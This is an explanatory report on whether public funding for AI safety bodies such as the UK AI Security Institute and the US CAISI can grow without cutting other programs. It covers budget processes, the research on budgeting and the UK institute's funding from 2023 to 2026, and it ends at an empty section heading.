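# Can government AI safety funding grow without taking money from other programs?

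## How a government program gets more money, and who can end up paying

Public funding for AI safety is the money governments spend on testing advanced AI systems, studying their risks and writing standards for them. Much of it goes to small bodies inside larger departments. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce.

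Government AI safety bodies mainly spend money on engineers, whom AI companies also want to hire, on time using the chips that run large models, and on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Developers release new models every few months and testing starts again each time, so these bodies need recurring funding. Whether their budgets can grow without another program shrinking depends more on how each government divides its money than on AI.

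### The American budget year

The US fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2026) gives the first Monday in February as the deadline for the president to send Congress a budget request, but the Congressional Budget Office reports that the fiscal 2027 request arrived on April 3. The request is not binding, but it shows what the administration wants. For NIST, the administration requested $854 million, down from the $1,847 million Congress provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

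Congress then settles a topline, the total it allows itself to spend on a group of programs. In the standard process, the House and Senate agree on a budget resolution, a joint plan that the president does not sign, which gives each chamber's Appropriations Committee one sum for the year. Each committee divides its sum among twelve subcommittees without a vote of the full House or Senate, and each subcommittee writes one bill within its share.

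The split matters a great deal for a small office. CAISI competes most directly with the other programs in the bill that funds NIST, which include the FBI, the federal prisons, the weather satellites, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves Numerous FY27 Subcommittee Allocations* (2026) puts the bill's share for fiscal 2027 at $77.3 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives a total of $81.1 billion. The difference is about twice NIST's whole budget.

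An agency gets money only when both chambers pass an appropriation and the president signs it. Most appropriations last one year, and each gives an agency lump sums in a few accounts. For example, NIST's research account held $1,249 million in fiscal 2026. The appropriations committees also write reports on how to divide the lump sums. Agencies generally follow these reports, although they are not binding. An agency can also shift some money after notifying the committees, so a program sometimes grows or shrinks without a new vote.

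Congress rarely enacts all its regular spending bills before the fiscal year starts on October 1. It has done so for only four years since fiscal 1977, most recently fiscal 1997, according to *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), an overview from Congress's research service. In other years Congress either lets agencies close or passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that usually keeps their funding at the previous year's rate. Under the text of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), agencies spend at their fiscal 2026 rate until December 11, 2026, and may not start any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026.

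A stopgap like this most affects programs that expected to grow. A program funded at $10 million a year gets about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11; at $30 million a year, it would get nearly $6 million. Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, and usually does so for work with a fixed date. The Census Bureau, for example, may spend faster than its 2026 rate to stay on schedule for the 2030 census. As of November 30, the most likely next step was another stopgap lasting into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

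### Authorized money and real money

News about new programs is often about authorizations, which are laws that create a program and suggest a funding level but provide no money. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget gives the example of a food inspection program with a five-year funding limit, which has nothing to spend until Congress passes an appropriation. Congress doesn't have to fund what it has authorized, and under House and Senate rules the authorized amount is a ceiling. Congress can also appropriate money for work that no current law authorizes, and Saturno and Lynch explain that the appropriation may then serve as its own authorization. An AI safety office can therefore receive money without a separate law authorizing it, and such a law doesn't guarantee it a budget.

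All of this applies to discretionary spending, which Congress decides each year. Mandatory spending is set by standing law and needs no annual vote. Much of it goes to entitlements, which are benefits, such as Social Security pensions, that the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies. The law that creates a mandatory program also provides its money, so the program does not compete for the money divided among the twelve annual appropriations bills. Congress funded immigration and border enforcement this way in 2026, when the Secure America Act gave them $70 billion. According to the American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*, that money would normally have gone through the annual bills.

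### What limits fiscal 2027

No statute caps total discretionary spending for fiscal 2027. The White House's *Budget Process* (2026) lists caps under a 2011 law that expired after fiscal 2021, then caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025 only, under the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. That act also includes a nonbinding limit of 1 percent annual growth through 2029.

Congress's own procedure still limits spending. Any member can object to a bill that exceeds its subcommittee's share. The House can set the objection aside by simple majority, while the Senate needs 60 votes. Even this limit was incomplete in April 2026. In a statement that appears in Hill Heat's *Continuation of Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Financial Services* (2026), the House committee conceded that Congress had not yet adopted a budget resolution and that it had no enforceable topline, but it divided up the money anyway.

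Civilian programs as a group can lose money even when no cap limits total spending. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, calculates in *House FY 2027 Appropriations Would Increase Spending Topline by $162 Billion* that the House bills would raise base defense funding by $234 billion and cut base nondefense funding by $9 billion. Total spending would rise by more than 9 percent, and no law requires the nondefense cut. Civilian funding is limited by a political bargain over how to divide money between defense and nondefense programs, and disagreement over that bargain kept the Senate committee from taking up any bills by the end of June.

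Lawmakers can spend more than a topline would otherwise allow by adopting an offset, which is a spending cut or new revenue that pays for the increase. Under the Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, new tax and mandatory spending laws should not add to the deficit, although Congress can exempt a law from this rule. The rule would cover a permanent AI safety fund but not an annual appropriation. Appropriators still use offsets. The National Taxpayers Union's *House FY 2027 Appropriation Bills Include Nearly $14 Billion of Rescissions* lists 51 cancellations of money that Congress had already approved, worth $13.7 billion, which the House bills put toward higher spending elsewhere. Some of that money might never have been spent, and cancelling it would then take nothing from any program, so an offset is weak evidence that another program lost money.

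### The British system

Every few years, Britain's finance ministry, the Treasury, runs a Spending Review that fixes each department's budget for several years. The June 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets, which cover things like buildings and large computers, up to 2029–30. These ceilings are called departmental expenditure limits, and they serve the same purpose as toplines in Washington. State pensions, most welfare benefits and debt interest fall outside the limits. The Treasury forecasts and manages this spending, which is roughly equivalent to American mandatory spending, year by year.

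Parliament has much less influence over spending than Congress does. The House of Commons votes on departments' funding every year, but it cannot increase the amount the government requests, and a government with a majority expects to win the vote. Ministers negotiate the amounts with the Treasury.

A department that wants more money for one program between spending reviews has three options. It can first look to move money from its other programs, though Treasury rules ordinarily stop it from spending capital money on salaries. It can ask for a higher limit at the Budget, the Chancellor's annual statement on taxes and borrowing. It can also apply to the Reserve, which the Treasury holds back for costs that are unforeseen, unavoidable and too big for the department to absorb. A planned expansion of a testing institute would not qualify, though an urgent new task might. Once a review has settled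 its budget, the British institute therefore has more security than its American counterpart but fewer chances to grow before the next review.

### Three routes, and four meanings of "taking"

In either country, a program's budget can grow through additive spending, an earmarked levy or reallocation. Additive spending increases a program's budget without cutting another program in the same budget. It requires a higher topline or money outside the topline, such as mandatory or emergency-designated funds. The spending caps of 2024 and 2025 exempted emergency spending in any amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fiscal Responsibility Act (FRA) in FY2025* (2025). Reallocation increases one program's budget by cutting another's or slowing its growth.

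An earmarked levy, such as a user fee, is a charge on an industry whose proceeds the law reserves for a stated purpose, often a regulator's costs. A levy can fund an agency without counting against the spending limit of its appropriations bill. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated $4,956 million for the US Patent and Trademark Office and entered the same amount in fees as an offset, so the office used none of the spending limit in the bill that also funds NIST. In Britain, a department generally needs the Treasury's agreement or a specific law to keep what it collects.

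Disputes over whether a program "took" money from others often depend on which of four meanings the speaker has in mind. The narrowest is a cut in the same account, or at least within the same agency. In 2018 the US Forest Service spent $2.6 billion fighting wildfires and moved $720 million out of its other programs to help pay for it. This kind of loss is easy to trace because the cut and the increase both appear in one agency's books. Congress responded by allowing firefighting money above a set base to be added on top of the spending limits from 2020.

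The money can also come from a cut elsewhere under the same topline, though this is harder to prove. In fiscal 2026, the total for the bill that funds NIST rose by $185 million, or 0.2 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Within that total, the Department of Commerce gained $744 million, while the science agencies, mainly NASA and the National Science Foundation, lost $712 million. The amounts nearly match, but the totals alone are not proof that appropriators traded one for the other.

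A program can also grow by using money that could have let other programs grow. This is even harder to see, because nobody's budget has to fall. The administration asked to raise the account for the 2030 census by $551 million in fiscal 2027, and each extra dollar for the census is one that other programs in the same bill can't use to grow. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the baseline, the amount from which negotiations start. The baseline is last year's amount, sometimes adjusted for inflation.

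The last kind of taking puts the cost outside the budget, on taxpayers, borrowers or an industry. Patent applicants, for example, bear the patent office's costs. When a government borrows for new spending, later taxpayers repay the debt, and households and firms may face higher interest rates, although an increase the size of an AI safety budget is far too small to raise rates noticeably. Additive spending can avoid the first three kinds of taking, but never this one.

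### A program that triples

A hypothetical safety program receives $10 million a year and seeks $30 million. It shares a $1,000 million budget with other programs, which receive the remaining $990 million. A set-aside (third row below) is a rule that reserves a fixed share of an existing budget for one purpose.

| Rule | Safety program | Other programs | Who pays the extra $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
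| No topline | $30 million | $990 million | Taxpayers, now or later through debt |
| Fixed topline | $30 million | $970 million | Whichever programs lawmakers cut |
| Set-aside of 3 percent | $30 million | $970 million | The other programs, whose joint share falls to 97 percent |
| Levy of $20 million | $30 million | $990 million | The companies charged, and perhaps their customers |

Under the fixed topline, a $20 million cut spread evenly takes 2 percent from each of the other programs. If it all comes from one $100 million program, that program loses a fifth of its budget, and its supporters have a strong reason to oppose the cut.

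Suppose instead that the topline grows by 3 percent, to $1,030 million. The safety program can have its $20 million and the other programs still gain $10 million between them, so no budget line falls. But the other programs grow by only 1 percent, instead of the 3 percent they would have received from an even split. If prices rise 2.5 percent a year, those programs can buy less than before, even though lawmakers can truthfully say they cut nothing.

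The set-aside gives the same result as the fixed topline in its first year. After that, the safety program's funding rises and falls with the whole budget, however much testing there is to do. If the budget grows to $1,100 million, the program gets $33 million without having to request the increase, and if the budget shrinks to $900 million, the program drops to $27 million. The rule takes money from the other programs every year it remains in force.

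If ten companies split the levy equally, each pays $2 million, and no other program loses money. The safety program keeps the full increase only if lawmakers leave its original $10 million of general funds in place. They may decide that a program with its own income no longer needs that $10 million and move it to other programs, which is known as supplanting. The safety program then has $20 million, the other programs have $1,000 million, and half of what the companies paid for safety has in effect gone to those other programs.

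## What research on budgeting predicts for a small new program

Since the 1960s, political scientists and economists have studied how often lawmakers make changes as large as tripling a program's budget, and which programs benefit. Their findings support conflicting predictions for a $10 million program. Most of the evidence is American, so it may apply less well to Britain, where ministers control spending far more tightly than US presidents do.

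### Growth from last year's base

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the classic account in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), drawing heavily on interviews with budget officials and legislators. He argued that nobody can weigh every program against every other each year, so the participants simplify. They treat the baseline, which he called the "base", as more or less settled and argue about the increase. They also expect each agency to get a "fair share", meaning its budget should rise or fall roughly in step with the others. Scholars call this pattern incrementalism. *Policy Macropunctuations* (Jones, Baumgartner and True, 2002) lists three reasons incrementalists give for it: officials can easily reverse a small mistake, they want stable expectations in a complicated setting, and the overlapping institutions of American government push them toward compromise.

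Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky put the account into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). They collected the requests that more than half of the non-defense agencies sent to Congress from 1947 through 1963, along with the amounts Congress granted, and looked for simple rules that would reproduce the numbers. The simplest pair is:

- Agency request: xₜ = β·yₜ₋₁ + ξₜ
- Congressional grant: yₜ = α·xₜ + ηₜ

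Here xₜ is the request for year t and yₜ is the appropriation. The agency multiplies last year's appropriation by β, and Congress grants a fraction α of the request. The terms ξₜ and ηₜ are random shocks that represent anything unusual. In more elaborate versions, the agency also adjusts its request for the gap between what it asked for and what it received the year before. For most agencies, at least one version fit the budget record closely.

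Without the shocks, the two equations combine into yₜ = αβ·yₜ₋₁, which is steady compound growth. If an agency always asks for 12.5 percent more than it has and Congress always grants 96 percent of the request, the budget grows by 8 percent a year (1.125 × 0.96 = 1.08). At that rate, a program that starts at $10 million needs about 28 years to reach $84 million. With inflation at 2.5 percent, that $84 million would buy only what $42 million bought at the start.

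Eight percent is also generous. The bill that funds NIST barely grew in fiscal 2026, so an office growing that fast would get far more than a fair share. Once a program wins a base, though, it tends to keep it. Dempster and Wildavsky, in *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process*, found that federal spending falls less in restrictive periods than it rose beforehand, so each cycle begins from a higher level.

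The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. This year's budget resembles last year's for almost any agency that survives, so a rule that multiplies last year's budget by a constant will predict this year's well even if growth varies between 2 and 15 percent. The political scientist John Wanat showed in 1974 that random data can produce the same regularities. The equations also need a value for last year's budget, which a new program doesn't have. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky always allowed for some cases outside their rules, and by 1974 they wrote that the process also produces "abrupt changes" once enough pressure has built up.

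### Competition inside a stable agency

Natchez and Bupp (1973) argue in *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process* that budget studies should measure programs rather than agencies. They studied the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear weapons and reactor work until 1975. They divided about 90 percent of its operating budget into 23 programs and followed them over fifteen years, through each stage of the annual review inside the executive branch. Because the programs differed greatly in size, Natchez and Bupp converted the amounts to a common scale and built an index of which programs were gaining or losing relative to the others.

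The total stayed stable, but programs within it grew and declined in what Natchez and Bupp describe as intense competition. Officials acted as "policy entrepreneurs" who had to build and keep support for their own programs, and they had to fight for money even to keep a program the same size. "There is nothing simple or automatic about continuing," they write. In 1961, President Kennedy cancelled one of the commission's best-known projects, a nuclear-powered aircraft it was developing with the Air Force, after about $1 billion of spending.

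If small AI safety offices compete for money in the same kind of market, the most important contest may take place inside NIST or the British science department, before legislators see a proposed budget. A rise in the agency's total budget would be weak evidence that the office's own budget had grown, and the program that lost money would often be another one in the same agency with a weaker advocate.

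But one agency is limited evidence for that conclusion. Natchez and Bupp left Congress out of their calculations, and the commission was unusual in keeping its accounts by program. Bupp had also worked there, and the commission supported the research. Anderson and Harbridge ran a much broader test in *Incrementalism in Appropriations*, using a reconstruction of the domestic discretionary budget from 1955 to 2002. Its smallest unit is the subaccount, a single line such as aid to the states for tree planting. They adjusted for inflation and grouped the annual changes by size, counting increases and cuts together.

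| Level of the budget | Changes up to 10% | 10% to 50% | 50% to 100% | Over 100% | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaccount | 47.2% | 29.2% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Agency | 53.5% | 33.6% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Appropriations bill | 41.0% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 16.0% | 14.7% |

Almost a quarter of the changes to single budget lines were larger than 50 percent, compared with about an eighth of the changes to whole agencies. As Natchez and Bupp had argued, gains and losses within an agency cancel out when researchers add them up. The figures exclude each line's first year because a percentage change from zero is undefined. When Anderson and Harbridge assigned each new line a notional $1,000 for the year before it began, the budget looked even less incremental.

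The group of changes over 100 percent includes lines that Congress cut to zero, so we can't conclude that one small program in ten doubles in a typical year. Anderson and Harbridge also assign money to the calendar year in which Congress approved it. If a bill slips from December to January, its funding can appear to collapse one year and double the next, which may explain part of the volatility, especially for whole bills. Lines also became steadier over time. Before 1980, 39 percent of changes were within 10 percent, compared with 52 percent afterward.

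The average subaccount received money from Congress in only about 12 of the 48 years in the data. Some subaccounts probably disappeared because Congress merged them with others, but a small program can't count on a permanent place in the budget.

### Long calm and sudden jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an explanation for the stability and the jumps in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Politicians can attend to only a few problems at once, so most programs run for years on established routines without senior attention. American institutions also slow change, because anyone who wants it has to overcome entrenched interests at several points. When decision-makers do turn to a program, they often see the problem in a new way and make one large change instead of a series of small ones.

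Jones and colleagues name three conditions that tend to set off such a change: a new way of thinking about a problem, the rapid mobilization of new groups, and changes in institutions, which can strengthen one another. A crisis often helps but isn't always necessary, and it doesn't determine the solution. Wars have had the most lasting effects on spending. After the Civil War, American military spending returned to its earlier level while domestic spending stayed at its wartime peak until the First World War.

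The statistical evidence comes from the distribution of budget changes. If each change were the sum of many small, independent influences, the changes would form a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no extreme ones. Baumgartner (2012) instead describes a very tall central peak, which he calls "extreme incrementalism", and a tail of increases so long that the graph groups everything above 150 percent together.

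This account offers more hope than Wildavsky's for growing a program from $10 million to $84 million. If one burst of attention raises the budget to $50 million and it then grows 8 percent a year, it passes $84 million seven years later. With 8 percent annual growth alone, that takes 28 years.

The same process can take money away. Jones and colleagues expect shocks to travel down more easily than up, because presidents and Congress can impose a change on every agency at once, while a small office has little means of pushing a change upward. Anderson and Harbridge found that the spread of changes across subaccounts was about 31 percent wider in years when party control of the House, Senate or presidency changed. The effect wasn't statistically significant for agencies or whole bills. Jones and colleagues found that party control didn't explain the largest shifts in total spending. The two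 results are compatible, because a new majority may reshuffle the small lines while leaving the total unchanged.

Critics have attacked both the evidence and its usefulness. A mixture of quiet and volatile programs would also give the distribution of budget changes a tall peak and long tails, even if no program ever moved from calm to crisis. Some researchers have argued that budget changes follow a power law, in which extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, caution against reading that pattern off a graph with logarithmic scales. Results also vary by setting. When Scott Robinson and colleagues studied Texas school budgets in 2007, they classed 60 percent of changes as small and fewer than 2 percent as large, and concluded that incrementalism described those budgets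 better.

For anyone planning a budget, the theory's larger weakness is that it doesn't forecast when a jump will come. An increase is easy to label a punctuation after it has happened. A useful test has to check whether attention rose before funding did, and whether the funding lasted after attention moved on.

### Local projects that everyone pays for

Lawmakers' funding decisions depend on the need to please their districts as well as on attention. *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) models what happens when a project benefits one district but taxpayers in every district pay for it.

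Suppose a project costs x and gives its district a benefit of b(x), which rises more slowly as the project gets bigger. The best size for the country is where the last dollar spent brings one dollar of benefit, or b′(x) = 1. But if n districts share the cost equally, the project's own district pays only x/n, so its representative prefers to keep building until b′(x) = 1/n. The waste grows with the number of districts sharing the cost, which economists call the law of 1/n. In the full model, representatives also count the jobs and contracts a project brings to the district as a benefit, which makes their preferred project larger still.

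Suppose ten districts split the cost of all their projects equally, and a project costing x brings its district benefits of b(x) = 2x − x²/20, both in millions of dollars. The efficient project costs $10 million and brings $15 million of benefits, for a net gain of $5 million. But because each district pays only a tenth of the cost of its own project, it prefers one costing $19 million, which brings it $19.95 million of benefits for $1.9 million in taxes. If all ten districts do the same, each pays $19 million in total and gains a net $0.95 million, instead of the $5 million it would gain if they all chose the efficient project. A district that cut back to $10 million alone would be worse off, because it would save $0.9 million in taxes and lose $4.95 million in benefits.

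Now suppose a safety program has the same total benefits, but everyone in the ten districts shares them equally. Each representative weighs a tenth of the benefit against a tenth of the cost and prefers the efficient size, $10 million. So the model doesn't imply that legislators will oppose such a program or want it too small.

A safety program is at risk when it shares a fixed budget total with local projects. Suppose ten local projects and the safety program each get $10 million. A representative who moves $1 million from safety to the local project gains $0.95 million in benefits for the district, while the district loses only about $0.1 million from the weaker safety program. All ten representatives face the same choice, and if they all move the money, the safety program disappears and each district has gained $0.95 million in benefits but lost $1.5 million. The program therefore needs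 a defender with authority over the whole budget, such as a party leader, a committee chair or a finance minister.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Baqir (2002), in *Districting and Government Overspending*, found that American cities with more council districts had considerably larger governments, after allowing for other influences. Electing council members citywide didn't remove the pattern, but concentrating power in the executive did. Knight (2003), in *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, tested the incentive more directly, using 1998 congressional votes on transportation projects. Members were more likely to support the projects when their own districts received more, and less likely when their constituents paid more of the tax. Crowley (2019), in *The Law of 1/n Revisited*, reviews a long series of tests with conflicting results. He suggests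 that large spending bills are hard to assemble, so spending need not keep rising as a legislature grows.

Baqir's finding about strong executives suggests that the model should fit Britain less well than the United States. Under the model, a US program could gain support by spreading its work across states, as defense contractors already do. An AI safety program that funded university laboratories in thirty states would have more supporters in Congress than one with a single office in Maryland. But it might do less good per dollar, because engineers who test frontier models benefit from working together.

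### Benefits with organized recipients

Legislators may find it hard to take the money from large benefit programs instead. *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson's comparison of Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut social spending, explains why. A cut to pensions imposes an immediate loss on people who know exactly what they have lost, while the gain to each taxpayer is small. People also react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. And people who receive the same benefit have a reason to organize to defend it. In May 1981, days after Reagan proposed a sharp cut to early retirement benefits, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing it.

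Governments that succeeded in cutting programs usually made the losses hard to see. In 1980, Thatcher's government began raising the basic state pension in line with prices instead of earnings, which cost pensioners little in the first years and a great deal later.

An AI safety institute is in the opposite position. If its tests prevented a serious accident, everybody would benefit, but nobody could tell that it had saved them in particular. It employs hundreds of people at most. Companies that value government testing might defend it, but they might also prefer a weaker institute. Pierson's argument therefore implies that a safety body is much easier to cut than a pension, whatever its merits.

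Most of the federal budget is closed to reallocation in the annual appropriations process. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the federal government spent about $6.8 trillion in fiscal 2024, including $4.1 trillion on mandatory programs and about $0.9 trillion on interest. The remaining $1.8 trillion, or roughly 27 percent, was discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year. About half of that went to defense, leaving about one federal dollar in seven for civilian programs. In its January 2025 outlook, the office projected that discretionary spending would shrink from about 6 percent of the economy to a little over 5 percent by 2035. Research has long received roughly a tenth of discretionary spending, so it has little protection when the total stalls.

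It is hard to tell from these shares alone whether entitlements have taken money from other programs. Anderson and Harbridge put mandatory spending, including interest, at 37 percent of the total in 1955 and about 70 percent in 2002, but domestic discretionary spending also grew over those decades. Defense was the category whose share of the budget fell steadily between 1952 and 1975, according to Jones and colleagues. No current law reduces appropriations when pension costs rise. But rising pension costs can add to deficits, and lawmakers who want to limit borrowing but are afraid to cut pensions look for savings in the part of the budget they vote on every year. The pressure on that part depends on how much borrowing they will accept.

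Pierson's critics think he underestimated how far benefits can fall. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme (2003) measured sickness, unemployment and work-injury insurance in 18 rich countries and found substantial cuts between 1975 and 1995, particularly in Britain. Jacob Hacker (2004) pointed out that a program can also lose value without being cut, if lawmakers fail to update it as people's needs change.

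Appropriators can also draw on mandatory money. *Informal Consequences of Budget Institutions in the US Congress* describes mandatory programs as "prefilled buckets" that appropriations staff use to meet demands for discretionary spending without exceeding their subcommittee's limit. They limit a mandatory program in an annual bill and count the difference as savings. For example, in the bill that funds NIST, Congress has often capped annual payments from the Crime Victims Fund, which collects criminal fines, and used the unspent balance to make room for other programs. The savings can exist mostly on paper, since the same balance may be counted again the next year. Even so, a safety office could in principle grow with room created this way, and an outsider would find the connection very hard to trace.

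### Whether earmarked money adds to a budget

A levy on AI companies would avoid most of these contests, provided that lawmakers don't respond by cutting general funding for AI safety. The best-known evidence on this kind of substitution, called supplanting, comes from American state lotteries, many of which reserve their profits for schools. A legislature can spend those profits on schools as required and still cut ordinary school funding by the same amount.

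Researchers cannot observe what a state would have spent without its lottery. In *The Lottery and Education* (1995), Charles Spindler followed school spending over time in several states and looked for a break when the lottery began. He concluded that legislatures had largely used the profits to replace general funds. In *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (2007), William Evans and Ping Zhang compared changes across many states, which helps separate the effect of a lottery from national trends. They estimated that between half and three quarters of each earmarked dollar became additional school spending. Their design is stronger, but states choose whether and when to adopt a lottery, and those that do may already be planning to spend more on schools.

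Studies of federal grants avoid some of that problem. In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004), Nora Gordon studied Title I, a federal program for poor children that allocated money partly by census counts. New counts abruptly changed some school districts' grants for reasons unrelated to their budget decisions. At first, total school spending rose by about as much as the grant. Within three years, local governments had offset most of the increase by cutting their own contributions, although federal law prohibits districts from using the grants to replace their own money. In a separate 2002 study of federal highway grants, Knight, the economist who studied the transportation votes, found that states cut their own highway spending by nearly the full amount of the grants.

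The timing in Gordon's results matters most for a new levy. One year after a fee begins, a budget comparison could show it adding every dollar, but four years later it could show much less. The analogy with school lotteries is loose, though, because gamblers have no say in school budgets. A few large companies paying for a testing body would watch its accounts closely and object if their fees replaced tax money without bringing faster or better tests.

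### Predictions for the cases

Each body of work leads to expectations that a budget history can contradict.

| Research | What should happen to a small safety or science program | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incrementalism | It grows by single digits each year, out of the general increase | Its budget multiplies within a few years and stays high |
| Competition between programs | It grows at the expense of other programs in the same agency | It grows while its sibling programs also keep growing as before |
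| Punctuated equilibrium | It grows in one or two jumps after public attention rises, and is exposed to sudden cuts | It jumps with no earlier rise in attention |
| Spending coalitions | It loses out under a fixed topline unless its money reaches many districts | It grows under a fixed topline with one office and no local spending |
| Entitlement politics | It is easier to cut than a program with organized recipients | It survives a general cut that pensions or health benefits don't |
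| Supplanting | A levy adds less than a dollar per dollar, and the offset appears after some years | General funds hold steady for a decade after the levy begins |

Some of these predictions conflict. Under incrementalism, reallocation is nearly invisible because other programs just grow a little more slowly, while Natchez and Bupp would expect identifiable programs to lose out. Other predictions can both be true. For example, a crisis could raise a program's budget in a single year, and competition inside its agency could then gradually reduce the increase.

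The eight cases can show where the money came from when a program grew, and which lawmakers or companies had a reason to keep paying. They can't show how often small programs succeed, because programs that never grew leave little history to study.

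## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

The British institute's budget has jumped twice, at its creation in 2023 and again in October 2026. In between, the budget shrank slightly while the department that housed the institute grew.

### Start-up money in 2023

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November it became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers promised to maintain its funding each year for the rest of the decade at the level of the 2024–25 financial year (April to March), as long as it could show that it still needed the money. The £100 million was therefore start-up money for more than one year, and treating it as an annual budget would wrongly suggest that the institute's funding was later cut deeply.

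It is hard to say what the £100 million displaced. The government had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) only in February 2023, from parts of other departments, so there was no earlier DSIT budget for comparison. The announcement named no program that would lose money. The sum was less than 1 percent of DSIT's annual spending, and a few delayed projects can free up that much without anyone deciding to cut anything.

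### The shelved computers of 2024

In August 2024, the month after it won the general election, Labour shelved two computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. One was an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other was an expansion of the AI Research Resource, a group of large computers that academics use for AI work. Ministers said the Conservatives had promised both without providing the money.

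Although the testing institute continued, little besides the timing suggests that the government cancelled the computing projects to pay for AI safety. If ministers were right that the projects had no funding, cancelling them freed no money for other programs. The institute also stood to lose from the cancellations, because the previous government had promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource.

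A week after the October 2024 Budget, the science secretary told MPs, in remarks published by UK Parliament, that the Chancellor had raised the department's research budget by 8.5 percent in real terms. In June 2025 the government revived both projects. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported a pledge of up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh supercomputer, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. Universities had lost about ten months and any work they had planned around the original dates.

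### A £240 million headline and a smaller budget

The June 2025 Spending Review also gave the institute £240 million. Civil Service World reported that this was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, in a settlement that raised DSIT's funding by £1.2 billion. It was hard to tell from the headline whether the £240 million was an increase.

In October 2025, *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (DSIT, 2025) listed £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a cash cut of 9 percent. According to a footnote, the money would "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about 16 percent less than the institute's budget bought in 2025–26.

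Most of the programs around it did better.

| Program (£ million) | 2025–26 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | 8,811 | 9,986 | +13% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 184 | 400 | +117% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 145 | +12% |
| UK Space Agency | 668 | 720 | +8% |
| National Academies | 217 | 235 | +8% |
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | −9% |
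| Contribution to EU programs | 2,736 | 2,200 | −20% |

Of the nine budget lines that DSIT published, only those for the institute and the EU contribution are lower at the end of the period than at the start. The EU line falls because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down and DSIT expects an automatic correction to what Britain pays. So no other program gave up money for AI safety in this settlement, and the institute's reduction left slightly more for other programs.

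The same pattern held in DSIT's detailed plans for 2026–27. *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (Horton, 2026) reported planned increases of £242.3 million in the department's day-to-day budget and £722.9 million in its capital budget. The day-to-day increase is about a fifth of the £1,177.5 million that DSIT reported for 2025–26. The largest increases listed in DSIT's memorandum to Parliament went to quantum technology (£223.5 million), broadband (£161 million) and a unit that pays for AI computing and invests in AI start-ups (£150.3 million). Space funding fell by £148 million, mainly because a one-off investment in the satellite company Eutelsat had ended.

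### The squeeze inside the research councils

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) distributes most of the government's research money, largely through research councils that each cover a group of subjects. Its total budget grows every year to 2029–30, but growth slows from 4.6 percent in 2026–27 to about 2 percent in each of the last two years. With inflation at 2 percent, the budget has almost no real growth in those two years.

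Some fields have already lost money. The Science and Technology Facilities Council funds particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics. In the House of Commons in March 2026, one MP warned that researchers in these fields would "feel the brunt of this funding crunch". The science secretary replied, in an exchange on Westminster Brief, that the council's budget was flat over the spending review, that it had overspent for about five years, and that other parts of UKRI had been covering the difference.

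UKRI has meanwhile committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, making it the agency's biggest single investment area for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. This is nearly seven times the institute's £240 million, and it pays mostly for developing and applying AI. If AI has taken money from physics, UKRI's own AI program is therefore a more likely cause than the testing institute. However, the overspending explains at least part of the physics cuts, and no published figure connects a particular physics grant with a particular AI one.

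Natchez and Bupp found this kind of competition inside the Atomic Energy Commission. The British institute was mostly outside it, because it had its own line in DSIT's plans and did not draw on the councils' money.

### The £120 million of October 2026

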